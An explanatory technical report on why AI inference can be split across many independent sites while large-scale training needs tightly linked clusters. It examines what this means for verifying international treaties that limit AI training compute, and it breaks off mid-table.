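# Why AI inference can be split across many sites, and what this means for verifying AI treaties

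## How a model is trained, how it answers requests, and why treaties look for clusters

Large AI models use computing power for training and inference. In training, a developer creates a model by running huge amounts of text and other data through it and adjusting it until its outputs are good. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer requests, without changing it. Both run on the same kinds of chip, often in the same buildings, but they put very different loads on the network between the chips. That difference matters for arms-control-style agreements on AI because several proposals would ban or cap the training of more powerful models while letting existing AI services continue. Inspectors would need to tell training from inference, or find the places where forbidden training could happen.

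### Weights, tokens and layers

A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units with connections from each layer to the next. Each connection has a strength, set by a number called a weight. Training adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains. The largest models have hundreds of billions of weights or more. Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model whose size is public, has 405 billion, which fill 810 gigabytes at two bytes per weight.

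A program called a tokenizer cuts text into words or pieces of words, called tokens, and replaces each token with a number. The network's first layer turns each number into a vector, a list of thousands of values, and the later layers multiply these vectors by the weights to transform them. The last layer outputs a probability for every token that could come next. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass.

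Most current models are transformers, whose layers each include a step called attention. This step updates each token's vector using the vectors of the tokens before it, so the model can represent "bank" as a lender in one sentence and a riverside in another. Attention also requires the model to keep a record of the text so far.

### Chips, memory and bandwidth

The chips that do this work are accelerators, such as Nvidia's data-center graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's TPUs. Policy proposals commonly measure computing power in H100-equivalents, named after an Nvidia chip. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defines the unit as 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory,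 which is too little to hold the weights of Llama 3.1 405B at two bytes each.

Besides computing, a chip has to fetch weights from its memory and often exchange results with other chips, and either step can limit how fast a job runs. *How to Scale Your Model* (Austin, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a guide for engineers that began at Google DeepMind, calls a job "communication bound" when the exchange takes longer than the computation. Past that point, adding chips no longer increases speed proportionally.

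Bandwidth is the amount of data that a link can carry per second, and its units are easy to confuse. Network engineers usually count in bits and chip designers in bytes. A byte is eight bits, so 25 Gbit/s (gigabits per second) is only about 3.1 GB/s (gigabytes per second). In their proposed treaty, Scher and colleagues use 25 Gbit/s between separate machines as one test of whether chips form a single cluster, because it exceeds what internet connections outside data centers provide. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) gives the chip-to-chip bandwidth of an H100 as 900 GB/s, against 64 GB/s for a high-end gaming card. The H100's figure is nearly 300 times the treaty's threshold.

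### One request, from prompt to answer

Suppose a user pastes in a contract of 20,000 tokens and asks for a summary. The work falls into two phases, prefill and decode.

During prefill, the accelerators process the whole input at once. In every layer, attention computes two vectors for each token, a key and a value. When the model processes a later token, it uses the earlier token's key to determine how relevant that token is, and weights its value accordingly. A token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it, so they don't change as the text grows, and the server stores them in a key-value (KV) cache. Prefill ends when the model produces the first token of the answer.

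Decode produces the rest, one token at a time. In each step, the server runs a forward pass for the newest token alone, reading the earlier keys and values from the cache and adding the new ones. A summary of 700 tokens takes about 700 passes, which must run in order because each needs the token produced by the last. Without the cache, the server would have to recompute the keys and values for the entire contract on every pass, as Gschwind (2025) notes in *AI: It's All About Inference Now*.

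The cache is large. *Understanding Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference With KV Offloading* (2026) gives a size of about 500 kilobytes per token for Llama 3.1 405B, so the contract needs about 10 gigabytes. The cache grows with the length of the text and the number of layers, and each request needs its own.

The phases also use the hardware differently. Prefill multiplies large matrices and reuses each weight for thousands of tokens, so the chip's arithmetic speed limits how fast it runs. In decode, the chip loads each weight from memory and uses it for a single token. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the arithmetic units as idle for much of this phase while they wait for data. Operators reduce this idle time by decoding many users' requests together, so that each load of the weights serves all of them.

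When the answer is complete, the server can delete the cache or keep it for a follow-up question. Processing the contract does not change the weights.

### One training step

Training starts with the same forward pass and then adds further steps. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) traces the path from raw text to network traffic. A developer first cleans and tokenizes the training text and cuts it into fixed-length sequences. Each training step runs a batch of these sequences through the model, which predicts the next token at every position. Because the data already contains the real next tokens, the chips can work on all positions in parallel instead of waiting for one prediction before making the next.

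The software then compares the predictions with the real text and condenses the errors into one number, the loss. A lower loss means better predictions. Next comes the backward pass, which works from the last layer to the first and calculates, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. The resulting list of corrections is the gradient. In the simplest version of training, the update is

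new weights = old weights − (learning rate × gradient)

where the learning rate is a small number that sets the size of the step. Practical methods also keep running records of past gradients, which take up further memory. Then the next batch arrives and meets a slightly different model. A large training run repeats this thousands or millions of times.

The gradient has one entry per weight. Avesani and colleagues estimate its size as the number of weights times the bytes per value. For a model like Llama 3.1 405B, at two bytes per value, that is another 810 gigabytes, recomputed at every training step. When a small model is trained on a single chip, the gradient stays in that chip's memory, but when many chips share the work, they have to send gradient data over the network.

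They have to share it because a run takes so many operations. The usual measure is FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations in a run, while FLOP/s is the rate at which a chip performs them. Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen H100s, using 8-bit arithmetic at half their peak speed, would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. At the same rate, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take them 200 years. To finish it in 100 days, a developer would need about 12,000 H100s.

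The common way to put so many chips on one job is data-parallel training. Each chip, or group of chips, holds a full copy of the model and works through its own part of the batch. As *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes, the copies then share their gradients and average them, traditionally after every batch. If N copies process equal shares, the combined gradient is

g = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) / N

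The averaged gradient is the same one that a single machine would have computed for the whole batch. All copies apply the same correction, so they remain identical. But no copy can properly begin the next step until it has the average, which requires a contribution from every copy. Serving requires no such averaging. Summarizing the contract changed no weights, so the copy that did it had nothing to average with the copy that was answering someone else.

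### Why verification began with large clusters

The draft by Scher and colleagues shows how an agreement might use the distinction. It would prohibit new training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require monitoring of those between 10^22 and 10^24. Further training of existing models would be capped at 10^23 FLOP. Existing services such as ChatGPT could keep running under supervision. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) gives the practical reason for such an exemption, which is that switching off all AI chips could sacrifice great economic value or disrupt critical services.

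Other proposals set different thresholds. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight sets of treaty and verification measures, four of which specify thresholds. The thresholds for banning training outright range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Two of the four also cap processing speed, one at 10^19 FLOP/s and the other at 10^20 FLOP/s, or roughly 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents. These plans mainly restrict training and permit inference, but a speed cap could also limit inference, since chips perform operations when serving users too.

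Whatever the threshold, someone has to check compliance. In 2023, Shavit, then at Harvard, published one of the first detailed schemes for doing so. It was based on the observation that the largest training runs used hundreds or thousands of specialized chips, connected by fast links, for weeks or months, and therefore left "a large physical and logistical footprint". Few organizations operate at this scale, and they are hard to overlook.

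Under the scheme, inspectors would check a sample of chips. Built-in software on each chip would save a fingerprint of the weights in its memory at random moments. The owner would keep records of every training run, and an inspector could check whether those records account for the fingerprint. Tracking chip sales would stop owners from hiding chips. A violator in a hurry needs many chips, and one incriminating chip is enough to expose the run, so inspectors can leave most chips unchecked. For a world with ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, Shavit estimated that 232,000 checks a year would give a 90% chance of catching a run of 10^25 FLOP within a month of its end. This would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency employed in 2021.

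Because the inspectors count chips, splitting a training run among several data centers would not by itself defeat the scheme. Small runs could escape detection, as could runs on hardware outside the tracking system. Shavit acknowledged early research suggesting that large-scale training on consumer chips with slow links might be possible, though substantially slower and more expensive. The scheme did not cover inference. Anyone can copy a finished model without leaving a trace, and it can run on consumer GPUs because, according to Shavit, inference needs far less bandwidth between chips than training does.

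In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) focused more on locating data centers. They reviewed ten methods for detecting unauthorized training runs and unauthorized data centers. Some need no cooperation from the suspected country, such as using satellites to spot cooling equipment and waste heat, or estimating a site's computing capacity from its electricity use. Others require access for inspectors or reporting functions in the chips. At the time, the most powerful models had taken about 10^25 FLOP to train, which favored methods that find large installations. Wasil and colleagues also listed ways to evade these methods, such as putting a data center underground or next to a power plant, and noted that remote methods are limited when computing power is spread across several smaller sites. They left detecting unauthorized inference to future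 work.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's 2025 brief *Verification of Frontier AI*, written by independent scientists, also argues that computing power is a good point of control, partly because large-scale development often takes place in large clusters, which are easier to monitor than data or algorithms. It describes a reporting system that would at first cover only large training runs. Koopmanschap and Barten are more cautious about searching for hidden sites, which in their analysis becomes much harder below about 10,000 H100-equivalents.

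Scher and colleagues write that, with the algorithms of 2025, training requires much higher bandwidth than inference, so inspectors could connect chips with slow cables that let them serve a model but not train one. Because this gap could close, their draft also restricts research into distributed training.

All of this depends on two technical claims. The first is that inference does not need a single large cluster. If that is true, a country can break up its clusters and keep its AI services, but it can also run AI on a large scale without a large cluster that others could detect. The second is that frontier training does need such a cluster. If that is false, the absence of large clusters is not evidence that a country is complying with a limit on training.

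## What makes requests independent of one another

The claim that inference does not need one large cluster rests on the independence of requests, a property that web services had long before language models. When two people search the web at the same moment, neither search needs the other's result, so different servers can handle them. Computer architects call this request-level parallelism. *Warehouse-Scale Computers*, a set of university course notes by Shanthi, contrasts it with traditional computer clusters, whose programs depend on one another more and communicate more often.

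For AI, the unit that handles requests is the serving instance, the group of accelerators that together hold one working copy of a model. A service has request-level parallelism if its instances can answer different requests at the same time and none of them needs anything that another instance computes. In symbols,

answer = F(request, random seed; weights, setup)

The server chooses each token according to the model's probabilities, using random numbers generated from the seed. The setup is the instance's software and hardware. For requests to be independent, each instance must have access to a complete copy of the weights, which stay fixed while it works. The request must contain everything else the answer depends on, such as attached documents and earlier messages.

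*Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller version of this formula that adds one input, the state of the batch, meaning the other requests that the same chips are processing. This input is also local to the instance, so nothing in the formula comes from another instance.

### One hundred instances, together or apart

If one instance completes r requests an hour, N identical instances complete N × r, provided enough requests arrive to keep them all busy. The total does not depend on the distance between instances, and no instance has to wait for another. The documentation of AWS Neuron, Amazon's software for its own AI chips, describes copies of a model that "never wait for each other", so one can be in prefill while another is in decode.

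Even at a single site, a large service can consist of many separate copies of a model. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) considers the simplest case, short requests to a model that fits on one chip. It finds that beyond a certain batch size, sending extra requests to additional copies is more efficient than enlarging the batch on one.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites Meta's figures for an instance of Llama 3.1 405B running on 16 GPUs: about 5,000 tokens per second in prefill and 1,000 in decode, counting all the requests in a batch. If every user wants a 700-token summary of a 20,000-token contract, each request takes up 4 seconds of an instance's time for prefill and 0.7 seconds for decode. One instance then produces about 766 summaries an hour, and 100 instances at one site produce about 76,600.

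If the 100 instances are moved to 100 separate sites, the total is still 76,600 an hour, because the instances exchange no data with each other in either arrangement. Only the path of the requests and answers changes, and both are small. The model has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits are enough to identify each token. A contract and its summary come to about 44 kilobytes, and a site handling them back to back needs an average of about 9 KB/s. Users may wait slightly longer for a distant site, and some sites may be idle while others are overloaded, but neither problem requires the instances to share their calculations.

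*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) compares training and inference traffic between two connected machines, each with two Nvidia A100 GPUs. Traffic averaged about 1 GB/s during training and about 10 KB/s during inference, with brief spikes as inference requests arrived. Two machines can't show how a frontier system behaves at full size, but the roughly 100,000-fold difference is the kind the formula predicts.

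### Other ways of dividing the work

Data-parallel training also runs many copies of one model, but those copies have to average their gradients. If the 100 copies of Llama were training, each would have to send and receive 810 gigabytes at every step, and one late copy would delay the other 99. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that a copy on 128 H100s would need 131 GB/s in each direction to match the pace of Meta's training run, about 6.2 seconds per step. That is about 1.5 million times the traffic of requests to the same number of chips doing inference.

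There are also several ways to split a single copy of a model, which is necessary when the copy does not fit on one chip. These methods work for both training and inference, and all of them create traffic inside an instance.

| Method | What each chip or group of chips holds | What passes between them | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request-level parallelism | A whole model and its own requests | Nothing | Never |
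| Data-parallel training | A whole model and its share of the batch | Gradients | Traditionally every training step |
| Tensor parallelism | A slice of each layer's weights | Partial results, to be added up | In every layer of every pass |
| Pipeline parallelism | A run of consecutive layers | Each token's vector, from one group of layers to the next | At each boundary, in every pass |
| Expert parallelism | Some of the model's experts | Token vectors, to the experts and back | At every expert layer |

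In tensor parallelism, each chip multiplies by its own part of a weight matrix, so no chip has the full result until the chips add their partial results together. *Characterizing Communication Patterns in Distributed Large Language Model Inference* (2025) describes this method as communication-intensive and dependent on the fast links inside a single machine. Pipeline parallelism requires less communication because data crosses only the p − 1 boundaries between p groups of layers. But the data at each boundary is a vector of intermediate values, which for Llama 3.1 405B has 16,384 entries and is about 33 kilobytes per token, compared with about two bytes for the token itself.

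Expert parallelism makes it harder to tell where an instance begins and ends. It applies to mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain many small sub-networks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a typical arrangement, in which each GPU keeps the KV caches of its own requests while the expert layers exchange tokens across the whole instance. Each GPU therefore seems to handle its requests independently, but it cannot finish an answer without the other GPUs in the instance.

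vLLM's *Data Parallel Deployment*, a manual page for a widely used serving program, separates the two situations. (Its "data parallel" means several copies serving users, without gradients.) For models without experts, each server can be "fully independent", with a router in front to divide the requests. Where copies share expert layers, they have to synchronize in every forward pass, and a copy with no requests must run empty passes so that the others can proceed. If one member disappears, the exchange between experts hangs, according to Ray's *Data parallel attention*, the documentation of a program for managing such groups. A group like this counts as one serving instance, however many copies of the attention layers it contains. Request-level parallelism begins between such groups, and how many chips each one needs depends on the model and the hardware.

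### Sharing a batch

An instance processes requests from unrelated users on the same chips at the same time. The requests share each reading of the weights, but no text passes between them. Each user has a separate KV cache, according to *What is your GPU waiting for?*, a guide from the Belgian chip-research institute imec.

*Generalized Parallel Scaling with Interdependent Generations* (Dong, Brandfonbrener et al., 2025) describes the numbers in a transformer as a block with three dimensions: the requests in the batch, the token positions in each request, and the values in each token's vector. Attention mixes information between positions, and the other main step, the feedforward layer, mixes the values within a vector. Neither mixes anything between requests, which is why requests are independent of one another. Some older neural networks did mix information between examples through batch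 normalization, which rescales each example using averages over the batch, but transformers use a replacement without this effect.

In practice, a server can answer the same request differently when it is busy. Computers round their results, so the order of an addition matters: (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) comes out as 0.1. Serving software uses the fastest way to add for each batch size, and a different order can change which token is chosen when two are almost equally probable. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports a test in which a Qwen model with 235 billion weights answered "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, always choosing the most probable token, and produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York"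 and eight as "New York City". When the researchers kept the order of the additions constant, all 1,000 answers matched.

The effect can also change answers. Xin and colleagues changed only the load on a server and got different answers to 33 of 1,319 math problems. Their software removes this dependence on load but takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per output token as the standard settings. *CoRun* (2026), another system for repeatable answers, also ties the random numbers to the request instead of its place in the batch, so moving a request does not change the numbers it gets. Repeatable answers would help inspectors check a declared workload by running it again. This variation does not undermine the independence of requests, because it comes from rounding. Text from neighboring requests does not leak into the answer, and no other instance is involved.

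### When one request needs another's answer

Requests from unrelated users easily meet this definition. A conversation is a harder case, because each turn depends on the ones before. Suppose the user with the contract asks a follow-up question. If the instance that wrote the summary still has the KV cache, it only has to process the new tokens. Another site could also answer if it received the whole conversation so far, about 44 kilobytes of text, and spent 4 seconds repeating the prefill. Sending the cache instead would mean moving about 10 gigabytes.

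Each turn in a conversation depends on the earlier ones, but the request includes those earlier turns. Operators still have a reason to keep a conversation in one place, because they can reuse cached work from previous turns. When Xin and colleagues replayed 600 requests from about 160 real chats, about 64% of the prompt tokens repeated the previous turn. The vLLM project advises operators to consider which instance holds which cache when they route prompts.

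It is even easier to split up many attempts at one problem, followed by a vote. One hundred sites can each try a math problem with a different random seed and send back their answers. If each site sent a complete solution of 10,000 tokens, the total would be about 2 megabytes. In *BatchParScale*, Raaschou-jensen, Kaya and Elliott (2026) consider this independence wasteful because if one attempt finds a useful lemma, the others can't use it until the end.

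Their remedy is to give each attempt access to some of the others' internal vectors while they run, so the attempts no longer meet the definition of independence. In ordinary sampling, the probabilities for the next token depend on the prompt and the earlier tokens of the same answer. In Bridge, a similar system built by Dong and colleagues, they also depend on the earlier tokens of every other answer to that prompt, because the answers exchange vectors throughout the model at each step. Bridge raised the share of competition problems that a model with seven billion weights got right on every attempt from 15.0% to 17.8%. BatchParScale's results are weaker, and its models often did no better than chance at retrieving a specific fact from another attempt.

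If such designs became standard, all attempts at one problem would have to run on one instance or on instances with fast links between them. Different problems could still go to different sites, because Bridge blocks any exchange between answers to different prompts, so the independent unit would be the set of answers to one prompt instead of a single answer.

Teams of AI agents usually communicate in text, which keeps them within the definition, because one agent's finished message becomes part of another agent's next request. If 100 agents on 100 sites each sent a 1,000-token report to all the others, the reports would add up to about 21 megabytes of traffic. Each agent would receive about 210 kilobytes, which takes under two seconds on a 1 Mbit/s link, slower than almost any home connection. Processing those 99,000 tokens would then take an instance about 20 seconds at the prefill speed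 above, so the link is not the bottleneck. Agents may still have to wait for one another's reports, but their instances can serve other requests in the meantime.

Adding sites does not speed up a single long chain of reasoning. Each new token depends on all the tokens before it, so a second site cannot continue the chain until the first has produced the earlier tokens. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026) describes an experimental design with the same constraint, in which separate sequences can advance together in a batch but the steps within each sequence stay in order. At an assumed speed of 50 tokens per second, a chain of one million tokens takes about five and a half hours. An operator with 100 sites could run 100 such chains at once, but each would still take that long. Making one chain faster requires a faster instance, for example one that splits each layer over more chips with fast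 links.

This limits what a scattered network of sites can do with its computing power. Dong and colleagues note that extra computing power improves results less when used for independent attempts than for longer reasoning, though very long reasoning also brings diminishing or even negative returns. Scattered sites are therefore best suited to work that divides into many separate tasks, such as serving many users or testing thousands of candidate solutions.

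### What still has to travel

A site needs the model's weights before it can answer requests. The weights of Llama 3.1 405B take up 810 gigabytes, which comes to 81 terabytes for all 100 sites. A site with a 1 Gbit/s connection would need just under two hours to receive them. At 1 Mbit/s, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers as a limit on links between groups of chips, the transfer would take about 75 days. Sites can pass the weights to one another, so the developer does not have to send every copy itself. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a relay of this kind between instances, built for reinforcement learning because the weights change during training.

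Each site receives the model once per version. With a new version every month, this transfer averages about 310 KB/s per site, over 30 times the traffic of the contracts and summaries, so most of the data that reaches a site running a text service can be the model itself. The timing of the transfer is flexible because the site can keep using the old version while the new one arrives. Once it has arrived, only requests and answers have to travel to and from the site.

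## The smallest group of chips that must stay together

A service spread over 100 sites still needs a small cluster at each one. In the Llama 3.1 405B example, every instance ran on 16 GPUs that exchanged data throughout each forward pass. An operator can move an instance to another city, but splitting its GPUs among 16 cities would make it too slow to use. The number of chips that must stay together depends first on how much memory the model needs.

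### Memory sets the minimum

An instance has to hold the weights and the KV caches of all the requests it is handling:

memory = (weights × bytes per weight) + (tokens in progress × cache bytes per token) + working space

DeepSeek-V3, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion weights, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). At 8 bits per weight, they take up 671 GB. GPUs usually come in servers of eight. Eight H100s with 80 GB each have 640 GB, which is too little to hold the weights. Eight H200s, a later version with 141 GB each, have 1,128 GB, which leaves 457 GB for everything else. vLLM's *DeepSeek R1*, a setup guide for a related model of the same size, uses eight H200s by default.

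The remaining memory limits how many requests the server can handle at once. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives the model's cache as 70 KB per token, about a seventh of Llama 3.1 405B's, because DeepSeek-V3 compresses the keys and values before storing them. The 20,000-token contract therefore takes up 1.4 GB, compared with about 10 GB for Llama. At most 325 such requests would fit into 457 GB, and fewer in practice, since the software needs working space and may store the same cache on several chips.

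Storing each weight in fewer bits lowers the minimum number of chips. Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights, four times as many as DeepSeek-V3. At 4 bits each, they take about 1,400 GB. According to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), the model barely fits into a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 GPUs and needs at least 16 B200s, which have less memory each.

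The number of chips is a poor guide to the size of a model, because some chips have very little memory. Usami, Vishwanath and Bethel (2026), in *Prefill/Decode-Aware Evaluation of LLM Inference on Emerging AI Accelerators*, ran Llama 2 7B, a small model, on a rack of 72 Groq chips. Each chip has only 230 MB of on-chip memory and no other memory, so the whole rack has 16.6 GB. The weights take up 13.5 GB and one request of maximum length takes about 2.1 GB, which leaves no room for a second request of that length. A single Nvidia A100 with 40 GB can run the same model. The Groq rack is faster, taking about 3 milliseconds per output token compared with 12 to 14 on the A100 when each serves one user.

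An operator can also go below the minimum by keeping most of the weights in a server's ordinary memory, which is slower but much cheaper. Zhao and colleagues mention software that runs the complete DeepSeek-V3 at nearly 20 tokens per second on a server that costs about $10,000 and has one consumer GPU. This works because the model is a mixture of experts and uses only 37 billion of its weights for any one token. The setup suits a single user but not a large service.

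### Why operators use more chips than that

A group of chips that can only just hold the weights has little memory left for users' requests. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) describes tests of a model with 1.6 trillion weights on H20s, Nvidia chips with modest arithmetic speed. One server with eight 141 GB H20s can run the model, but it can hold only one request with an input of one million tokens. With expert parallelism, 16 chips can hold 32 such requests and 32 chips can hold 128. Doubling the number of chips from 16 to 32 quadruples the capacity because each chip stores a smaller share of the weights and has more room for caches. The 32-chip group also has more traffic between servers, however, and at some loads the 16-chip group produced 3.6% to 20% more output per chip.

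Mixture-of-experts models also need many simultaneous requests to run cheaply. In a model without experts, each reading of the weights serves the whole batch. DeepSeek-V3, however, has 256 experts in most of its layers and sends each token to only eight of them, plus one that all tokens share. In a batch of B tokens, the average expert therefore receives

B × 8 / 256 = B / 32 tokens

In decode, each request usually contributes one token per step. With 8 of a layer's 256 experts used per token, 32 requests give an expert only one token on average, but the chips still have to read most of the experts' weights. If the model chose experts evenly, a batch of 64 requests would use 1 − (1 − 8/256)^64, or about 87%, of the experts in a layer. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) makes a matching allowance of about 13% for unused experts in its analysis of a similar model on 16 H20s. Aleph Alpha's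 *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) concludes that such models need far more users than other models to achieve the same economies of scale.

For each expert to process 32 tokens at a time, an operator needs 1,024 simultaneous requests. If each request concerns a 20,000-token contract, the caches alone fill about 1,440 GB, more than eight H200s can hold. The caches and weights together need at least 15 H200s, which in practice means two servers. The cheapest way to serve many users therefore takes more than the technical minimum of one server.

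The links between the chips also affect the speed that each user gets. Zhao and colleagues work out an upper limit for a system in which every chip holds one expert and processes 32 tokens at a time. Each token is a list of about 7,000 values. The system sends each value to the experts as one byte and returns it as two, and nine experts process every token. With links of 400 Gbit/s, or 50 GB/s, the exchange takes

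(3 bytes × 7,000 values × 32 tokens × 9 experts) / 50 GB/s ≈ 121 microseconds

The system alternates between two batches to keep the chips busy, so every layer involves two of these exchanges. Over 61 layers, the exchanges take 14.8 milliseconds per token, which limits the speed to 67 tokens per second. With the 900 GB/s links of Nvidia's NVL72, a rack that connects 72 GPUs, the limit rises to about 1,200 tokens per second. Zhao and colleagues present both figures as theoretical, since real systems lose time elsewhere.

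The same formula shows why the chips have to stay together. If each chip had only a 1 Gbit/s connection, the exchanges would take 5.9 seconds per token, and the 700-token summary of the contract would take more than an hour.

### Prefill and decode on separate machines

Most large services now split a request between two groups of machines. One group does the prefill and sends the KV cache over the network to the other, which does the decode. *Mooncake* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how Moonshot AI's chatbot Kimi works this way. According to *ARK* (2026), the separation has since become a central principle of two industry-led serving projects, Nvidia's Dynamo and llm-d.

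When both phases share the same chips, a long prefill can delay the next token for users whose answers are already being generated. The phases also suit different hardware. *Rethinking Heterogeneous System Disaggregation for Subquadratic Attention* (Tschand, Oswald and colleagues, 2026) calculates that Nvidia's Rubin GPU can perform 758 8-bit operations in the time it takes to read one byte from memory, far more than decode can use. A recent Groq design can perform 8.2, which is much closer to what decode needs. Even operators who use one type of chip can benefit from separating the phases. LMSYS used H20s with 96 GB of memory for prefill, where a cache doesn't have to stay long, and the 141 GB version for decode.

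According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, the smallest unit DeepSeek used was 32 GPUs in four servers for prefill and 320 GPUs in 40 servers for decode. The GPUs were H800s with 80 GB each, so a decode unit had 25,600 GB of memory, 38 times what the weights need at 8 bits. Each decode GPU held only one expert in each layer with experts, so it had few weights to read per step. Of the 320 GPUs, 64 held either the expert that all tokens share or an extra copy of one of the busiest other experts, because a single overloaded expert delays the whole group.

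By March 2025 the decode unit had shrunk to 18 servers, and prefill used four, according to Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025), which summarizes DeepSeek's own description. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) gives the same sizes, 144 and 32 GPUs, and reports that each decode GPU produced an average of 1,850 tokens per second. One decode unit therefore produced about 266,000 tokens per second, enough for about 13,000 users at 20 tokens per second each. An operator with a tenth as many users would have little reason to build a unit that large.

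Others have reproduced the design with fewer chips. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes a version on 96 H100s in which each eight-GPU server processed 52,300 input tokens or produced 22,300 output tokens per second. LMSYS's *Deploying Kimi K2 with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes a similar system for an earlier Kimi model on 128 H200s.

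The groups in the newest published setups are smaller still, although the models are larger. vLLM tested Kimi K3 with eight GPUs for prefill and 16 for decode. *ISER-MoE* (2026), a study of balancing load between experts, ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro on a GB300 NVL72, a current 72-GPU rack. It used one to five prefill groups of eight GPUs each and one decode group of 16 or 32. The largest setup handled 2,626 requests at a time with 56 GPUs, so a whole system for thousands of users fitted into one rack. About 95% of the input was already in the cache, which is common when coding agents resend a long history with every step. A service with less repetition would need more prefill groups for the same number of users.

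| Published | Model | Weights | GPUs in a prefill group | GPUs in a decode group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 32 | 320 |
| March 2025 | DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 671 billion | 32 | 144 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 8 | 16 |
| August 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on H20s | 1.6 trillion | 16 or 32 | 16 or 32 |
| November 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on GB300s | 1.6 trillion | 8 | 16 or 32 |

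At least part of the decline comes from newer chips having more memory and from storing weights in 4 bits. Some new models reduce the need for memory further. *HySparse2* (2026) describes a 49-layer design in which the prefill machines hold only the first 25 layers, which cuts their memory needs by nearly half.

When prefill and decode run on separate groups of chips, each request needs both groups, so the smallest independent unit is a prefill group plus a decode group. The two groups can be farther apart than the chips within each group, because the cache moves between them only once per request, while the chips that share DeepSeek-V3's experts exchange data more than 100 times for every token.

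Some operators may also split the decode phase. One method puts attention on GPUs and the feedforward layers on chips like Groq's, but data then has to cross between the two kinds of chip twice per layer for every token. Tschand and colleagues propose a split with fewer crossings, and estimate that it would produce 31% to 56% more tokens per unit of energy than the best GPU-only setup. Their estimate is based on measurements from eight modified GPUs that stood in for the mixed hardware. These designs need fast links between the different chips, so they don't make it easier to spread an instance over several sites.

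### Sending the cache to another site

Even a single transfer per request can be slow. Decode cannot begin until the cache arrives, and *Lynx* (2026) finds that fetching the cache of a long text can take over half a second even at 400 Gbit/s. *SMARTGEN* (Luo, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested rented GPUs with a 25 Gbit/s network, typical of cheaper cloud servers. For 48,000 tokens of input, the transfer took 6.5 times as long as the prefill. Sending the most important parts of the cache first, as the paper proposes, made the second token of an answer arrive up to 4.3 times sooner.

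Agents make the imbalance worse. When an agent adds a short tool result to a long history, prefill processes only the new tokens, but the cache of the whole history may have to move. *An Optical KV Cache Network for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026) examined a week of records from one application at Alibaba. In a typical hour, the average transfer took 1.1 times as long as the average prefill.

These problems have kept the two phases in the same data center. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), published in April by Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University, proposes to separate them. It starts from the rate at which one instance produces cache during prefill:

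Φ = S / T

S is the size of the cache for an input of a given length, and T is the time that prefill takes. A prefill cluster with N GPUs, and P GPUs per instance, has N / P instances, so the outgoing bandwidth it needs is

B = (N / P) × Φ

The bandwidth needed depends heavily on the type of attention. MiniMax-M2.5 uses dense attention, in which every layer stores keys and values for every token. One instance running on eight H200s with an input of 32,000 tokens produces about 60 Gbit/s of cache, so a cluster of 512 H200s, with 64 instances, would need 3.8 Tbit/s. Ring-2.5-1T uses hybrid attention. Only one layer in eight stores data for every token, and the rest keep a summary of fixed size. At the same input length, each instance produces 2.6 Gbit/s, so the cluster would need about 170 Gbit/s.

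Longer inputs can reduce the bandwidth requirement, because beyond a certain length the prefill time grows faster than the cache. With inputs of 128,000 tokens, the 512-GPU cluster running Ring-2.5-1T would need less than 100 Gbit/s. Slower chips would also reduce the requirement by increasing T, so a low Φ does not always mean an efficient system.

The paper's case study uses an internal Moonshot model with one trillion weights, where three out of four layers keep a fixed-size summary. The model runs on two clusters connected at about 100 Gbit/s. The remote cluster has 32 H200s, which are fast at arithmetic, and does only prefill. The local cluster has 64 H20s and can do both prefill and decode. Every instance uses eight GPUs. Inputs average about 27,000 tokens, and outputs are 1,024 tokens.

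The system sends only requests with more than 19,400 new tokens, about half of the total, to the remote cluster, because sending every request would overload it and waste bandwidth on short inputs. Shorter requests stay in the local cluster, where three instances do prefill and five do decode. The paper compares this design with 96 H20s in one place, and with a simpler split in which the H200s do all the prefill and the H20s do all the decode.

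| | Requests per second | Average wait for the first token | Wait exceeded by the slowest 10% |
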